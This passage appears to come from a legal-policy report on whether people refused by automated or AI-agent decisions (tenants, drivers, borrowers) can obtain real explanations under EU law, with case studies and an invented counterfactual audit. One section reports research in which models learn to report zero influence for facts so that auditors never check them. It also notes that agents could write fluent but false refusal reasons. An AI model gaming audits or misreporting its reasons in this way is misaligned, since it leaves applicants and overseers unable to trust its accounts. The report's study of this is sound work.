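The applicant can then rely on Article 15. Neither the reply about the fairness of screening nor "Did not meet our criteria" would satisfy it, because neither identifies any of her data. The reply that the agent would have accepted her if she had not missed the phone bill is the sort of explanation the judgment describes, but it must also be true, which is harder for the landlord to guarantee.

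A landlord might instead send an intermediate reply, saying that the agent looked at her income, her time in the job and her payment record, and that applicants with weaker payment records are less likely to succeed. She would learn which data the agent used and something about how it used them, but not that one bill was decisive or that her salary was high enough. Some courts might accept this as a description of "procedure and principles", although it would be little help to someone deciding whether to contest the refusal. The judgment leaves national courts to decide how specific an explanation must be, and controllers have a reason to see how little detail those courts will accept.

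Sending her the agent's instructions would be a poor solution too. The instructions may be long, and the agent may not have followed them, just as the models in Weller and Barkett's credit study did not follow the lender's policy. A landlord who quotes the instructions in good faith could therefore be describing principles that the agent never applied to her.

The landlord might want to keep the reason secret so that future applicants cannot game the checks. But EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The developer of a screening product may be able to show that its scoring method meets these conditions, but it is difficult to see how the landlord could show the same for the fact that he turned someone down over a phone bill.

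### What changes when an agent decides

CK's case involved one score and one refusal. An agent may take many steps before it refuses someone, and any of them could settle the outcome. Suppose a landlord's AI agent ranks 80 applications after a quick look at each, reads the top 20 carefully and rejects the rest. An applicant ranked 35th was rejected because of the ranking, so a description of how the agent assesses the files it reads carefully would not explain her rejection. The landlord can explain to her "the procedure actually applied" only if he has a record of the ranking.

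Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a suitable record, an auditable chain from the source data to the effects of the agent's action, with an entry for each handover between agents. They distinguish the model's output from the agent's decision and from the action it then takes. In the landlord's case, the entries would include the credit report, the ranking, the conclusion that the applicant was unreliable, and the letter. This record shows where the application failed, but it does not prove why the model ranked it low.

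Several companies may also be involved. A credit bureau supplies a score, a software firm provides the agent, an AI developer runs the model, and the landlord signs the letter. After *SCHUFA*, the bureau may owe the applicant an explanation of its score if the agent relied on it heavily. The landlord owes her one for his own decision. The software firm and the developer will often be processors, which handle data on behalf of the controller, here the landlord, so she would normally have to direct her request to him. He can pass on only what his suppliers have kept and agreed to give him, so he should settle this in his contracts with them before anyone complains.

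The duty to explain the logic is tied to solely automated decisions, so it may not apply when a human approves the agent's decisions. But EU data protection authorities have long held that "a token review" by a human does not change a decision's status, as Rijo notes. If the landlord's assistant approves 200 refusals in an afternoon without opening a file, those refusals are still solely automated. A Dutch court took a similar view of Uber's reviewers.

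If the assistant reads the files and sometimes overrules the agent, the refusals are probably outside Article 22. The applicant could still obtain a copy of her data, but the GDPR would not clearly entitle her to an account of the logic. This is odd, because the assistant may have agreed after finding the agent's fluent summary convincing, in which case the agent's reasons still matter a great deal. Under *SCHUFA*, the agent's recommendation could itself be the decision if the assistant drew strongly on it. But that case involved two separate companies, and a court might treat a recommendation within one organisation differently.

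### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers both the system and the decision. It lets a person ask a deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies when the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system's output, whether or not a human took part. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not explicitly require the deployer to identify what would have changed the outcome.

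Annex III of the Act lists systems for recruitment, public benefits and creditworthiness as high-risk. It does not mention screening tenants for private flats. An agent that estimates whether someone can pay the rent may still count as assessing creditworthiness, and the Act's recitals explain that category partly by the effect of credit scores on access to housing. An agent that only checks references and pet ownership would be harder to include in that category.

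Article 86's right to an explanation also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, nevertheless describes the right as cumulative with Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 should matter most where the GDPR's right does not apply, such as when a human really reviews the agent's work.

The date Article 86 takes effect is hard to establish. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules on classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and most duties for those systems, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the consolidated timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list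 it among the exceptions. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the amendment did not change the dates of obligations it did not specifically address.

On its face, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so the right to an explanation does not yet cover any system. An applicant could reply that Annex III already names the high-risk systems, and that legislators who wanted to delay Article 86 would have listed it among the delayed provisions.

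The transitional rules seem to strengthen the deployer's argument somewhat. The Act applies to operators of most high-risk systems already in use before the December 2027 date only if the systems' design later changes significantly. A landlord who installs his agent before then might avoid Article 86 for even longer. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. Until a court rules on the question, an applicant with a choice would do better to rely on the GDPR.

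### A stronger right for borrowers

People who apply for consumer loans have a clearer right. Article 18 of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, requires lenders to assess whether a borrower can repay. If the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can request human intervention, which includes:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
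- a chance to give her own point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

The word "involves" makes this broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. It still applies to a lender that has an employee approve each refusal, however carefully the employee does so. The lender must also tell a rejected applicant that it used automated processing and how she can contest the decision. The explanation must address the assessment of her own creditworthiness, so a general description of the lender's model is not enough.

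The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due to apply from 20 November 2026, so there has been almost no time to see how lenders respond. It covers consumer credit but not ordinary tenancies, so the applicant for the flat would have a stronger right to reasons if she had asked a bank for a loan to pay the deposit.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to many digital laws, including the rules that these rights depend on. Of its two main parts, the one on the AI Act became the July 2026 regulation, while the one on data protection is still a proposal (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

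The Commission's text would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to a position paper by EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. The three grounds for automated decisions would remain, so this change might matter less than the new test of necessity. Under current law, a company may have difficulty showing that it needs an automated decision for a contract if a human could have decided equally well. Under the proposal, that possibility alone would no longer show that automation was unnecessary. The landlord could let his agent refuse tenants even if he had time to read the applications himself.

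The proposed changes to access requests would affect explanations more directly. They amend Article 12, which sets the conditions for using the right of access in Article 15. EDRi says that controllers could refuse, delay or charge for requests that they consider abusive or excessive. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), a report on a study for the European Trade Union Institute, gives the example of a company resisting a request from a worker who wants evidence for an employment dispute. Similarly, the landlord might object that an applicant wanted his agent's reasons to support a discrimination claim and not to protect her data. Yet the CJEU based the right to an explanation on people's need to contest decisions, so a controller could refuse a request because of the same purpose that justifies it.

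In their study, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposals to four past workplace cases and concluded that workers would have found it harder to win. This is an informed prediction by critics, and courts could interpret the new wording narrowly. The Czech industry confederation, by contrast, argues in a June 2026 paper (SPCR, 2026) that legal ambiguity about automated decisions discourages innovation, and that a list of explicit legal grounds would fit better with the AI Act. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, insists that simplification "does not mean lowering standards" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

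National governments have been less enthusiastic. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22. The Council agreed its final position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, concentrates on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, and does not mention automated decisions. The Commission's Article 22 proposal could still survive, because it will be part of the negotiations between the institutions.

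Those negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position. McGrath hopes it will have one in the first quarter of 2027, but Duball quotes a parliamentary adviser, Kai Zenner, who expects the talks to run past the usual February target. As of early December 2026, Articles 15 and 22 are unchanged, and the CJEU's interpretation of them still applies.

### How other legal systems divide the two duties

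French administrative law imposes separate duties to publish rules and to explain individual decisions. Larger public bodies must publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. An authority must also disclose when a decision relies on an algorithm. The person affected can then ask how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, what operations it performed, and which parameters it applied to her situation, with their weights where relevant. She could compare the two accounts to check whether the authority had applied its published rule to her, which makes decoupling easier to detect than under most other laws.

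These duties suit a program that calculates a benefit from fixed conditions. An authority using a language model would struggle to state the parameters and weights that the model applied to one claimant. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that authorities must control their algorithms well enough to explain in detail how they worked in the person's case. It also barred authorities from relying solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval. A deployed model does not usually rewrite itself, but the duty to explain would still be a serious obstacle for authorities, though none of these rules apply to private landlords.

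On 5 February 2026, the United Kingdom loosened its rules on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 of its version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Rijo explains that organisations may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except where the decisions involve sensitive data such as health information. The safeguards include giving people information about the decisions made about them and letting them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. This information could be much less than the reasons for a decision. British courts may take account of the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, but it does not bind them.

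American credit law is narrower but much more explicit about generic reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require a lender to give the applicant its principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The reasons must be specific. Under the regulation, it is not enough to cite the lender's internal standards or policies, or to say that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score, so "Did not meet our criteria" would plainly break the rule. But under the official commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short, so a lawful letter can still leave her unsure what to change.

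The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 on how it applied to complex algorithms. The guidance said that a lender could not fail to give specific reasons because its model was too opaque to explain, or tick the closest reason on the agency's sample form if that was not the actual one. The agency withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The statute and the regulation still require specific reasons, but lenders can no longer rely on the guidance for the agency's view of how that requirement applies to AI. The rules normally cover credit, not rental applications.

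Laws in two American states will soon cover more than credit. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that covered housing, jobs and loans, among other areas, and would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how much an AI system contributed to it. Legislators have since revised the law, and the new version takes effect in January 2027. California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. They entitle people to a plain-language account of the logic the technology used to process their information and how the business used the output to make a decision about them. But the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and only businesses above certain thresholds, so a landlord with a handful of flats could use the same agent as a large property company without having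 to give applicants that account.

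## What do people receive when they ask why?

EU law entitles many people to an explanation of an automated decision, but the organisation that made the decision writes the explanation. Ride-hailing drivers and consumers given credit scores have challenged these explanations in court for years. Most of the explanations they received were general, and several organisations denied having made an automated decision. Only dissatisfied people sue, so these cases are a poor measure of how often explanations are bad.

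### Drivers who asked Uber and Ola for reasons

With the help of the App Drivers & Couriers Union, a group of London drivers took the ride-hailing company Uber and its Indian competitor Ola to court in Amsterdam. Metikoš (2023) writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") that the drivers wanted to know how the companies' algorithms assigned passengers, set fares and estimated the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

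Six of the Uber drivers had received very little explanation. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of their case, reports that Uber accused them of "having engaged in fraud or activities that may otherwise harm Uber" and deactivated their accounts. When they asked for more information, Uber sent a PDF with a general description of the personal data involved. The accusation is generic, since it would fit a driver who faked trips as well as one who threatened a passenger. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of a related case, reports that Uber's privacy notice at the time listed nearly the same conduct as grounds for deactivating users. If both summaries have the wording right, Uber gave these drivers a line from its policy as the reason for its decision.

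The drivers had only limited success at first. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that Ola's software deducted money from drivers for rides it classed as invalid. In March 2021 the district court ordered Ola to tell drivers the main criteria for these deductions and the role each played. Gellert and his colleagues believed that no European court had recognised such a right before. But the court rejected the requests about other systems, such as the one that assigned rides, because the drivers had not shown that these affected them significantly. Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed also lost. Uber said its Operational Risk team had made those decisions, and the court treated this as proven under Dutch civil procedure because the drivers did not dispute it.

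The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed much of this in April 2023. Four drivers were contesting Uber's closure of their accounts. Uber's software had checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and Uber said two members of the risk team had then made the final decision. BDK Advokati reports that three of the drivers had received messages with no details of what they had supposedly done. The court saw no evidence that Uber had given these three a chance to respond. It found that Uber had not shown that the review by a team in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in WageIndicator's translation, so it treated the three decisions as solely automated.

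The fourth driver's message did describe the behaviour behind the deactivation, and this driver lost. Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the court accepted this as a sign of real human involvement. Four cases prove little, but a link between detailed messages and human involvement makes sense, since someone who has interviewed a driver has something specific to write about. An AI agent could send a detailed message about a driver nobody had spoken to, and the detail would then no longer be a sign of human involvement.

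According to the English version quoted by the drivers' union, the court ordered the companies to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and how much each one counted "at an aggregate level". The information also had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for the decision. A company could meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, the landlord could truthfully say that payment history makes up a third of his agent's assessment, and the refused applicant would still not know about her phone bill. Metikoš reads the judgment as requiring a real explanation of the decision, and criticises the court for granting this right only when a decision is solely automated. Austria's data protection authority had granted a similar request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

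Uber and Ola argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The court replied that this risk could not justify withholding everything, because the companies could disclose part of the information and still protect their secrets.

### What Uber sent after it lost

Uber did not fully comply with the order. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the union ADCU, the company gave the drivers more information about its human reviewers, whose work the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. It did not explain the profiling or the factors and logic the software had used, and it argued again that the decisions had not been automated.

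In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had failed to comply in the cases of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. The penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000 after 146 days. The judge wrote that Uber may be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model.

The union supported the drivers and had no reason to present Uber's position favourably. Unlike the press release, Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that the court found Uber's explanation to a third driver sufficient. This suggests that Uber chose not to explain the other two decisions adequately rather than being unable to, although the third decision may have been easier to explain.

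Uber's emphasis on its reviewers also resembles the symbolic compliance that Edelman found among employers, who could point to an office and a procedure when asked about a decision. A driver who learns that two trained employees followed a protocol still doesn't know which trips looked fraudulent.

Uber maintained that people had made these decisions. It also said the rulings concerned only "a few specific drivers from the UK" whom it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020, according to the trade publication TaxiPoint.

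### The Dutch regulator's fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, submitted the complaints to the French regulator, and the Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

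The authority found that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. CNIL, the French regulator, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in its announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026). The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about automated decision-making, and noted that Uber had since stopped the violations.

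Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never permanently deactivated these drivers without human review, and that drivers could dispute a suspension. It considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

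That number covers a single year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers the whole case concerns. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, but the authority found that it had. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" closed accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. That wording may only be a loose paraphrase, and the appeal should settle whether Uber automated permanent deactivations.

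The fine is less informative about what a good explanation contains. The authority fined Uber for breaching the prohibition on solely automated decisions and for not telling drivers that software was deciding, which it had a duty to do when it collected their data. A company could correct both failings and still send vague replies to drivers who ask what they did wrong.

### Credit scores in Austria and Germany

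CK, the Austrian phone customer, had won a ruling against Dun & Bradstreet, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce it on 13 January 2020, according to the Vienna court's request for guidance from the CJEU (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022). Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) adds that Dun & Bradstreet provided no further information during the enforcement proceedings. The CJEU gave its judgment more than five years after the city's refusal, and the case then returned to the Vienna court. It is unclear whether CK has since received a usable explanation.

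Less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association to draw attention to the right. But later cases have shown that an agency can still dispute a lot before it has to explain a score.

One agency denied making automated decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that a court rejected this denial for the same reason the CJEU gave in *SCHUFA Holding*. Anyone who did not go to court would have received only the denial.

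Another applicant has been waiting since April 2021, when he first asked an agency what data it held about him. The data protection authority ruled in January 2022 that the agency had failed to give him the required information about automated decisions, and a court upheld that ruling in November 2025. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, annulled the lower court's judgment.

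A mail-order company had looked up this man's score in April 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether a customer may pay later or in instalments, and their software may automatically refuse customers whose scores are too low. But the lower court had not established whether the company refused him anything. It ruled that the score's potential to influence such decisions was enough. The agency objected that it should not have to explain a decision it might have influenced "irgendwie, irgendwo, irgendwann" ("somehow, somewhere, sometime"). The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed that the right applies only if a concrete decision significantly affected the person.

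This is a sensible reading of a right to have a decision explained, but it puts people in an awkward position. The agency knows how it calculated the score and the shop knows how it used the score, but the customer may know neither. A shopper who sees only "pay now" at the checkout may not realise that software has refused her anything. Tenants could face the same problem if a landlord's agent never replies to the people it ranks too low, or if it relies on another company's score.

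German courts have heard similar disputes involving SCHUFA itself. In September 2026, Janal (2026) criticised the German case law in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*. The title plays on the EU principle of effectiveness, which requires national courts to make EU rights usable in practice. The following month, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on four of these cases. According to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, it held that SCHUFA cannot use trade secrecy as a blanket defence and must explain how it weighs each type of data. The court also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. A court in Dresden must now rehear the four cases and decide how much SCHUFA has to reveal.

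A weight for each type of data would be a big improvement on a bare score. But a consumer would still learn mainly about SCHUFA's general method unless SCHUFA also told her which of her own entries had lowered her score, and by how much.

### Replies to ordinary requests

Few researchers have tested how organisations answer people who have no lawyer. Jacob Dexe, Jonas Ledendal and Ulrik Franke did so in 2020 by having Swedish insurance customers ask seven companies how they set the price of home insurance. Together, these companies held 90 to 95 per cent of the market. The customers cited their GDPR right to meaningful information. Some companies replied with lists or examples, and others described the logic of their pricing. At least three probably took longer to reply than the law allows.

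Dexe and a larger group repeated the exercise in 2022 with 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. They again found omissions and shortcomings, and suggested that companies might interpret the duty differently because the GDPR's language versions differ.

These studies are useful because the customers had no dispute with their insurers, so the sample did not consist of the worst cases. But this also means the studies provide less evidence about refusals. The customers asked how the companies set premiums, and a general description is a fair answer to that question. A test closer to the refused tenant's situation would use requests from people whom a company had just turned down, and check whether each reply named a fact about the person and whether that fact had affected the decision.

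In 2024, thirty-two European data protection authorities examined how organisations handle access requests, and 1,185 organisations responded. About two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average to high. This is more encouraging than the court cases, but it covers access requests of every kind, most of which only require an organisation to hand over a copy of someone's data. The authorities also relied heavily on the organisations' own reports.

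### Reasons for removing posts and suspending accounts

Online platforms produce far more explanations than landlords or lenders do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to give users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons for removing a post or suspending an account. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, whether it used automation, and which law or term of service the user broke. Platforms must also file these statements in a public database, without personal data.

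Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. That is about 3.5 million a day, far too many for people to write individually. They compared the statements with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X's data was the least consistent. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues examined another 131 million statements from November 2023. The great majority of statements in the database cite the platform's own terms instead of a law.

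Citing a platform's terms is no better than saying "did not meet our criteria" unless the platform also identifies what in the post broke them. One of the database's original categories, "scope of platform service", could cover almost anything a platform prefers not to host. But counting generic entries in the database would exaggerate how vague platforms are with their users, because the entries omit personal data, including some details that would make a reason specific, and the user may have received a fuller message.

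The database is more useful for studying how platforms act across many cases. A user can read only her own statement, which may look reasonable. Researchers found the inconsistencies because they could compare millions of statements with each other and with the platforms' reports. No comparable database exists for refused tenants or borrowers.

### Could technical methods produce a lawful answer?

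A company that wants to explain a score properly may use a tool such as LIME or SHAP, but lawyers are not convinced that these tools are good enough. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars several kinds of technical explanation of automated decisions, then questioned them online and in interviews. The scholars' views ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and the researchers could not conclude that any single method complied with the GDPR. They also suspected that some of the scholars did not fully understand how the methods work, so even a favourable opinion would not have settled whether a method complied.

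In 2024, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya, Marco Huber and colleagues examined what several areas of European law require of an explanation, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. They concluded that each area has different requirements and that existing methods do not fully meet them. The main weaknesses were correctness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model did, and estimates of how confident one can be in the explanation. Babic and Cohen also base their objection to these tools on correctness. Correctness matters more now that the CJEU has ruled that people are entitled to know the principles "actually applied" to them.

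*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) proposes a way to rank explanation methods for use under the AI Act. A legal expert sorted the Act's requirements by features such as who receives the explanation and what it has to explain, and the researchers matched them to the properties of each method. The ranking can help a company choose a method, but a high rank means only that the method has more potential to comply than the others. A court would still have to judge the explanation a particular person received.

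### What carries over to AI agents

Most of this evidence concerns scoring models and rule-based software. CPO Magazine's *Uber Draws Second-Largest Ever GDPR Fine Over Automated Driver Suspensions* points out that the conduct behind the fine predates the release of ChatGPT. The replies in these cases came from companies' staff, lawyers and templates, and no language model explained its own decision to a driver or a borrower.

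Uber feared that drivers would learn to evade its fraud checks and that competitors would copy the checks, and SCHUFA wanted to protect its method. A company that replaces its software with an AI agent will probably have much the same concerns. It can also still claim that an employee made the final decision, or that the decision belonged to another company.

The companies' ability to answer may change more. Software that applies dozens of fixed rules can record which ones a driver triggered, so Uber could probably have found the reason if it had kept the records. A landlord whose AI agent weighed a whole file at once may have no such record, and may be unable to comply with an order to produce one.

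Vague replies may also become rarer, but false replies would be harder to spot than vague ones. The Amsterdam judges could tell from reading Uber's messages that they lacked details. If Uber had sent each driver a fluent account of three suspicious trips, the judges would have needed other evidence to discover whether different trips had triggered the deactivation.

### Enforcement ahead

In 2027, national data protection authorities will investigate recruitment in parallel as part of the European Data Protection Board's coordinated action. Employers already use AI to screen applicants, so this could produce some of the first official evidence about replies from newer systems. A questionnaire about procedures would mostly collect policy-level justifications. If the authorities also requested a sample of rejection letters with the files behind them, they could compare the reasons given with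 the facts of each case.

The proposed Digital Omnibus could make it harder for workers to obtain such evidence themselves. The European Trade Union Institute's study applied the proposal to the Amsterdam cases and found, according to Turki's summary, that workers might have to make more specific requests, challenge refusals or get legal help to see information their employer already holds. Ponce Del Castillo, one of the researchers, warns that without this information, workers may be unable to show that their employer monitored them illegally.

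The study also argues that the proposal's looser test of necessity would have given Uber a stronger defence in the deactivation case. That would help Uber justify letting software decide, but the drivers would still have a right to an explanation. The rules on access requests may therefore matter more to someone who mainly wants to know why.

A new lawsuit against Uber relies on data obtained through access requests. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the claim, alleges that Uber uses machine learning to decide which rides to offer drivers and how much to pay them, and that drivers cannot tell how their behaviour affects their income. The foundation used the requests to collect data on completed rides, which it gave to the consultancy Oxera. In a preliminary estimate, Oxera found that 48 per cent of the drivers in the Dutch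 data now earned less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7 per cent had lost income, by an average of £5,337.

These are a claimant's figures, and Uber can contest them in court. But no driver could have calculated them from an explanation of a single fare. The foundation needed data from many drivers to look for a pattern in Uber's pay. Under the Omnibus proposal, Uber could try to refuse requests for such data on the grounds that the drivers wanted it for a lawsuit.

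## How can an explanation of a single decision be tested?

Anyone who can rerun the agent can run a counterfactual test of a refusal letter by changing a fact the letter cites and checking whether the decision changes. Reading the letter isn't enough to tell whether it is true, however detailed it is. A single rerun proves little, because the agent might have decided differently anyway. A useful audit needs many cases and a measure of how often decisions change by chance.

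### An invented audit of 200 refusals

The following audit and its figures are invented. An auditor takes 200 applications that a landlord's agent refused. The landlord has told the agent to keep the screening criteria confidential, but 100 of its refusal letters name one fact about the applicant as the main reason. The other 100 give only a generic reason.

The auditor reruns the decisions in three ways:

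- She reruns all 200 files unchanged. The agent accepts 16 of them, or 8 per cent, including 8 of the 100 applicants whose letters named a fact.
- She takes those 100 files and changes the cited fact to a value typical of accepted applicants, for example by deleting a missed bill. The agent accepts 40.
- She restores the cited fact and changes one that the letter did not mention, drawn at random from the other weak points in the file. The agent accepts 24.

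Chance accounts for about 8 acceptances in every 100, so the effects are

cited facts: 40 − 8 = 32 percentage points

uncited facts: 24 − 8 = 16 percentage points

The facts cited in the letters had about twice the effect of other weak points in the same files, so the letters contain information. But 60 of the 100 applicants would have been refused again even if they had fixed the problem named in their letter.

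The difference between cited and uncited facts is probably not due to chance. The agent accepted 10 applicants whichever fact changed, 30 only when the cited fact changed, and 14 only when the uncited fact changed. If cited facts mattered no more than uncited ones, the last two groups should be about the same size, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2 per cent of the time.

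A letter can cite a real reason and still fail the test, because a refusal can have two reasons that are each sufficient, as in Arunkumar's housing example. In 14 of the 60 failures, changing the uncited fact alone was enough to reverse the refusal, so the letter probably cited the wrong fact. For the other 46, the auditor changes both facts at once, and the agent accepts 20. In those 20, the cited fact did count, but the letter left out another fact that the applicant needed to know. The agent still refuses the remaining 26, so those refusals must involve some other fact. A few cases in each group will be there by chance.

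The 100 generic letters cite no fact to test, but the auditor can still change one randomly chosen weak point in each file. The agent then accepts 30 of these applicants, 22 more than expected by chance. Many of the refusals therefore depended on a particular fact that the agent could have named in the letter.

These rates describe the letters as a group. To judge one applicant's letter, the auditor has to repeat each run. If the agent refuses the woman ten times out of ten with the missed phone bill included, and accepts her nine times out of ten with it removed, her letter was right.

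### Separating an effect from chance

The invented 8 per cent is within the range that researchers have found in real agents, though they measured it slightly differently. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, gave an agent 16 invented patients and ran each case ten times without changing anything. Their main model chose differently in 8.7 per cent of the pairs of identical runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted the figure, so an auditor has to measure it for the agent in question.

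Vague instructions may increase this variation. The main model's decisions differed in 2.2 per cent of pairs about sending a patient to intensive care, but in 17.9 per cent about whether to urge caution with controlled drugs, for which the researchers had given it no criteria. The instruction "Prefer reliable tenants" is just as vague. Developers can reduce the variation by making a model always pick its most probable next token. Doing so eliminated the variation in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model they accessed over the internet still sometimes produced different decisions.

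The way an auditor counts changes also matters. Suppose she reran a mixture of accepted and refused applications and counted every difference between the original and edited files, in either direction. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected share of differing pairs is

chance variation + δ²

where δ is the change in the probability of acceptance and the chance variation is an average over both versions of the file. An edit that raised an applicant's chances by 10 percentage points would add only 0.1² = 0.01, or one percentage point, and she could easily miss it. The invented audit avoids this problem by comparing acceptances after an edit with acceptances after no edit, so a 10-point effect shows up as 10 points.

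Some edits change a model's output regardless of their content, so Rastogi compared each missing fact he supplied with an irrelevant sentence. In his most favourable experiment, only one of the two additions changed the output in 32 cases, and in 25 of those it was the relevant fact. The landlord's auditor could similarly try a trivial edit, such as changing the name of the phone company. If trivial edits led to 15 acceptances in 100, she should subtract 15 instead of 8.

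She should also keep the layout of the file the same. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), repeating an audit changed 0.52 per cent of decisions, while reversing the order of the answer options changed 38 to 73 per cent for some basic models. The software that reads the answers also needs checking. Rastogi found that his program had misread 17.1 per cent of the answers he could check, because it recorded the option the model had rejected as the one it had chosen. If he had not corrected this error, he would have reported six reliable effects instead of four.

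### Why an audit must include uncited facts

An auditor with little money might test only the facts that the letters cite. This seems efficient, but it rewards an agent for citing less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, analysed the problem as a game. A model reports how strongly each fact influenced its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor changes a fact *n* times, observes how often the answer changes, and deducts the squared difference between the report and that observed rate. The expected penalty for each fact checked is

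(*p* − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/*n*

where *p* is the reported influence and Δ the true one. An honest report makes the first term zero, but the second remains because a few reruns give only a rough estimate. With a true influence of 0.5 and three reruns, an honest model still loses 0.25/3, or about 0.083, on average. If the auditor checks facts in proportion to their reported importance, a model that reports every influence as zero is never checked and loses nothing.

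A program that calculated the best-scoring report under this rule hid 36.9 per cent of the facts. When the auditor used a tenth of the checks on facts chosen regardless of what the model had reported, about 98 per cent of the model's reports became truthful. The total number of checks stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested five Qwen and DeepSeek models, which almost always chose to report nothing when they could see a table of the payoffs. They adapted much less when they had only a description of the rule. A landlord's agent is therefore unlikely to learn to leave facts out by itself, but a developer who used audit scores as a training reward could teach it to.

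### Telling the three causes apart

To find out whether the letters are poor because of inability, the landlord's instruction or a learned tendency, the auditor has the agent write them again under different conditions. She keeps the 200 decisions the same, since changing the instructions could also change whom the agent refuses. She then tests each newly cited fact as before.

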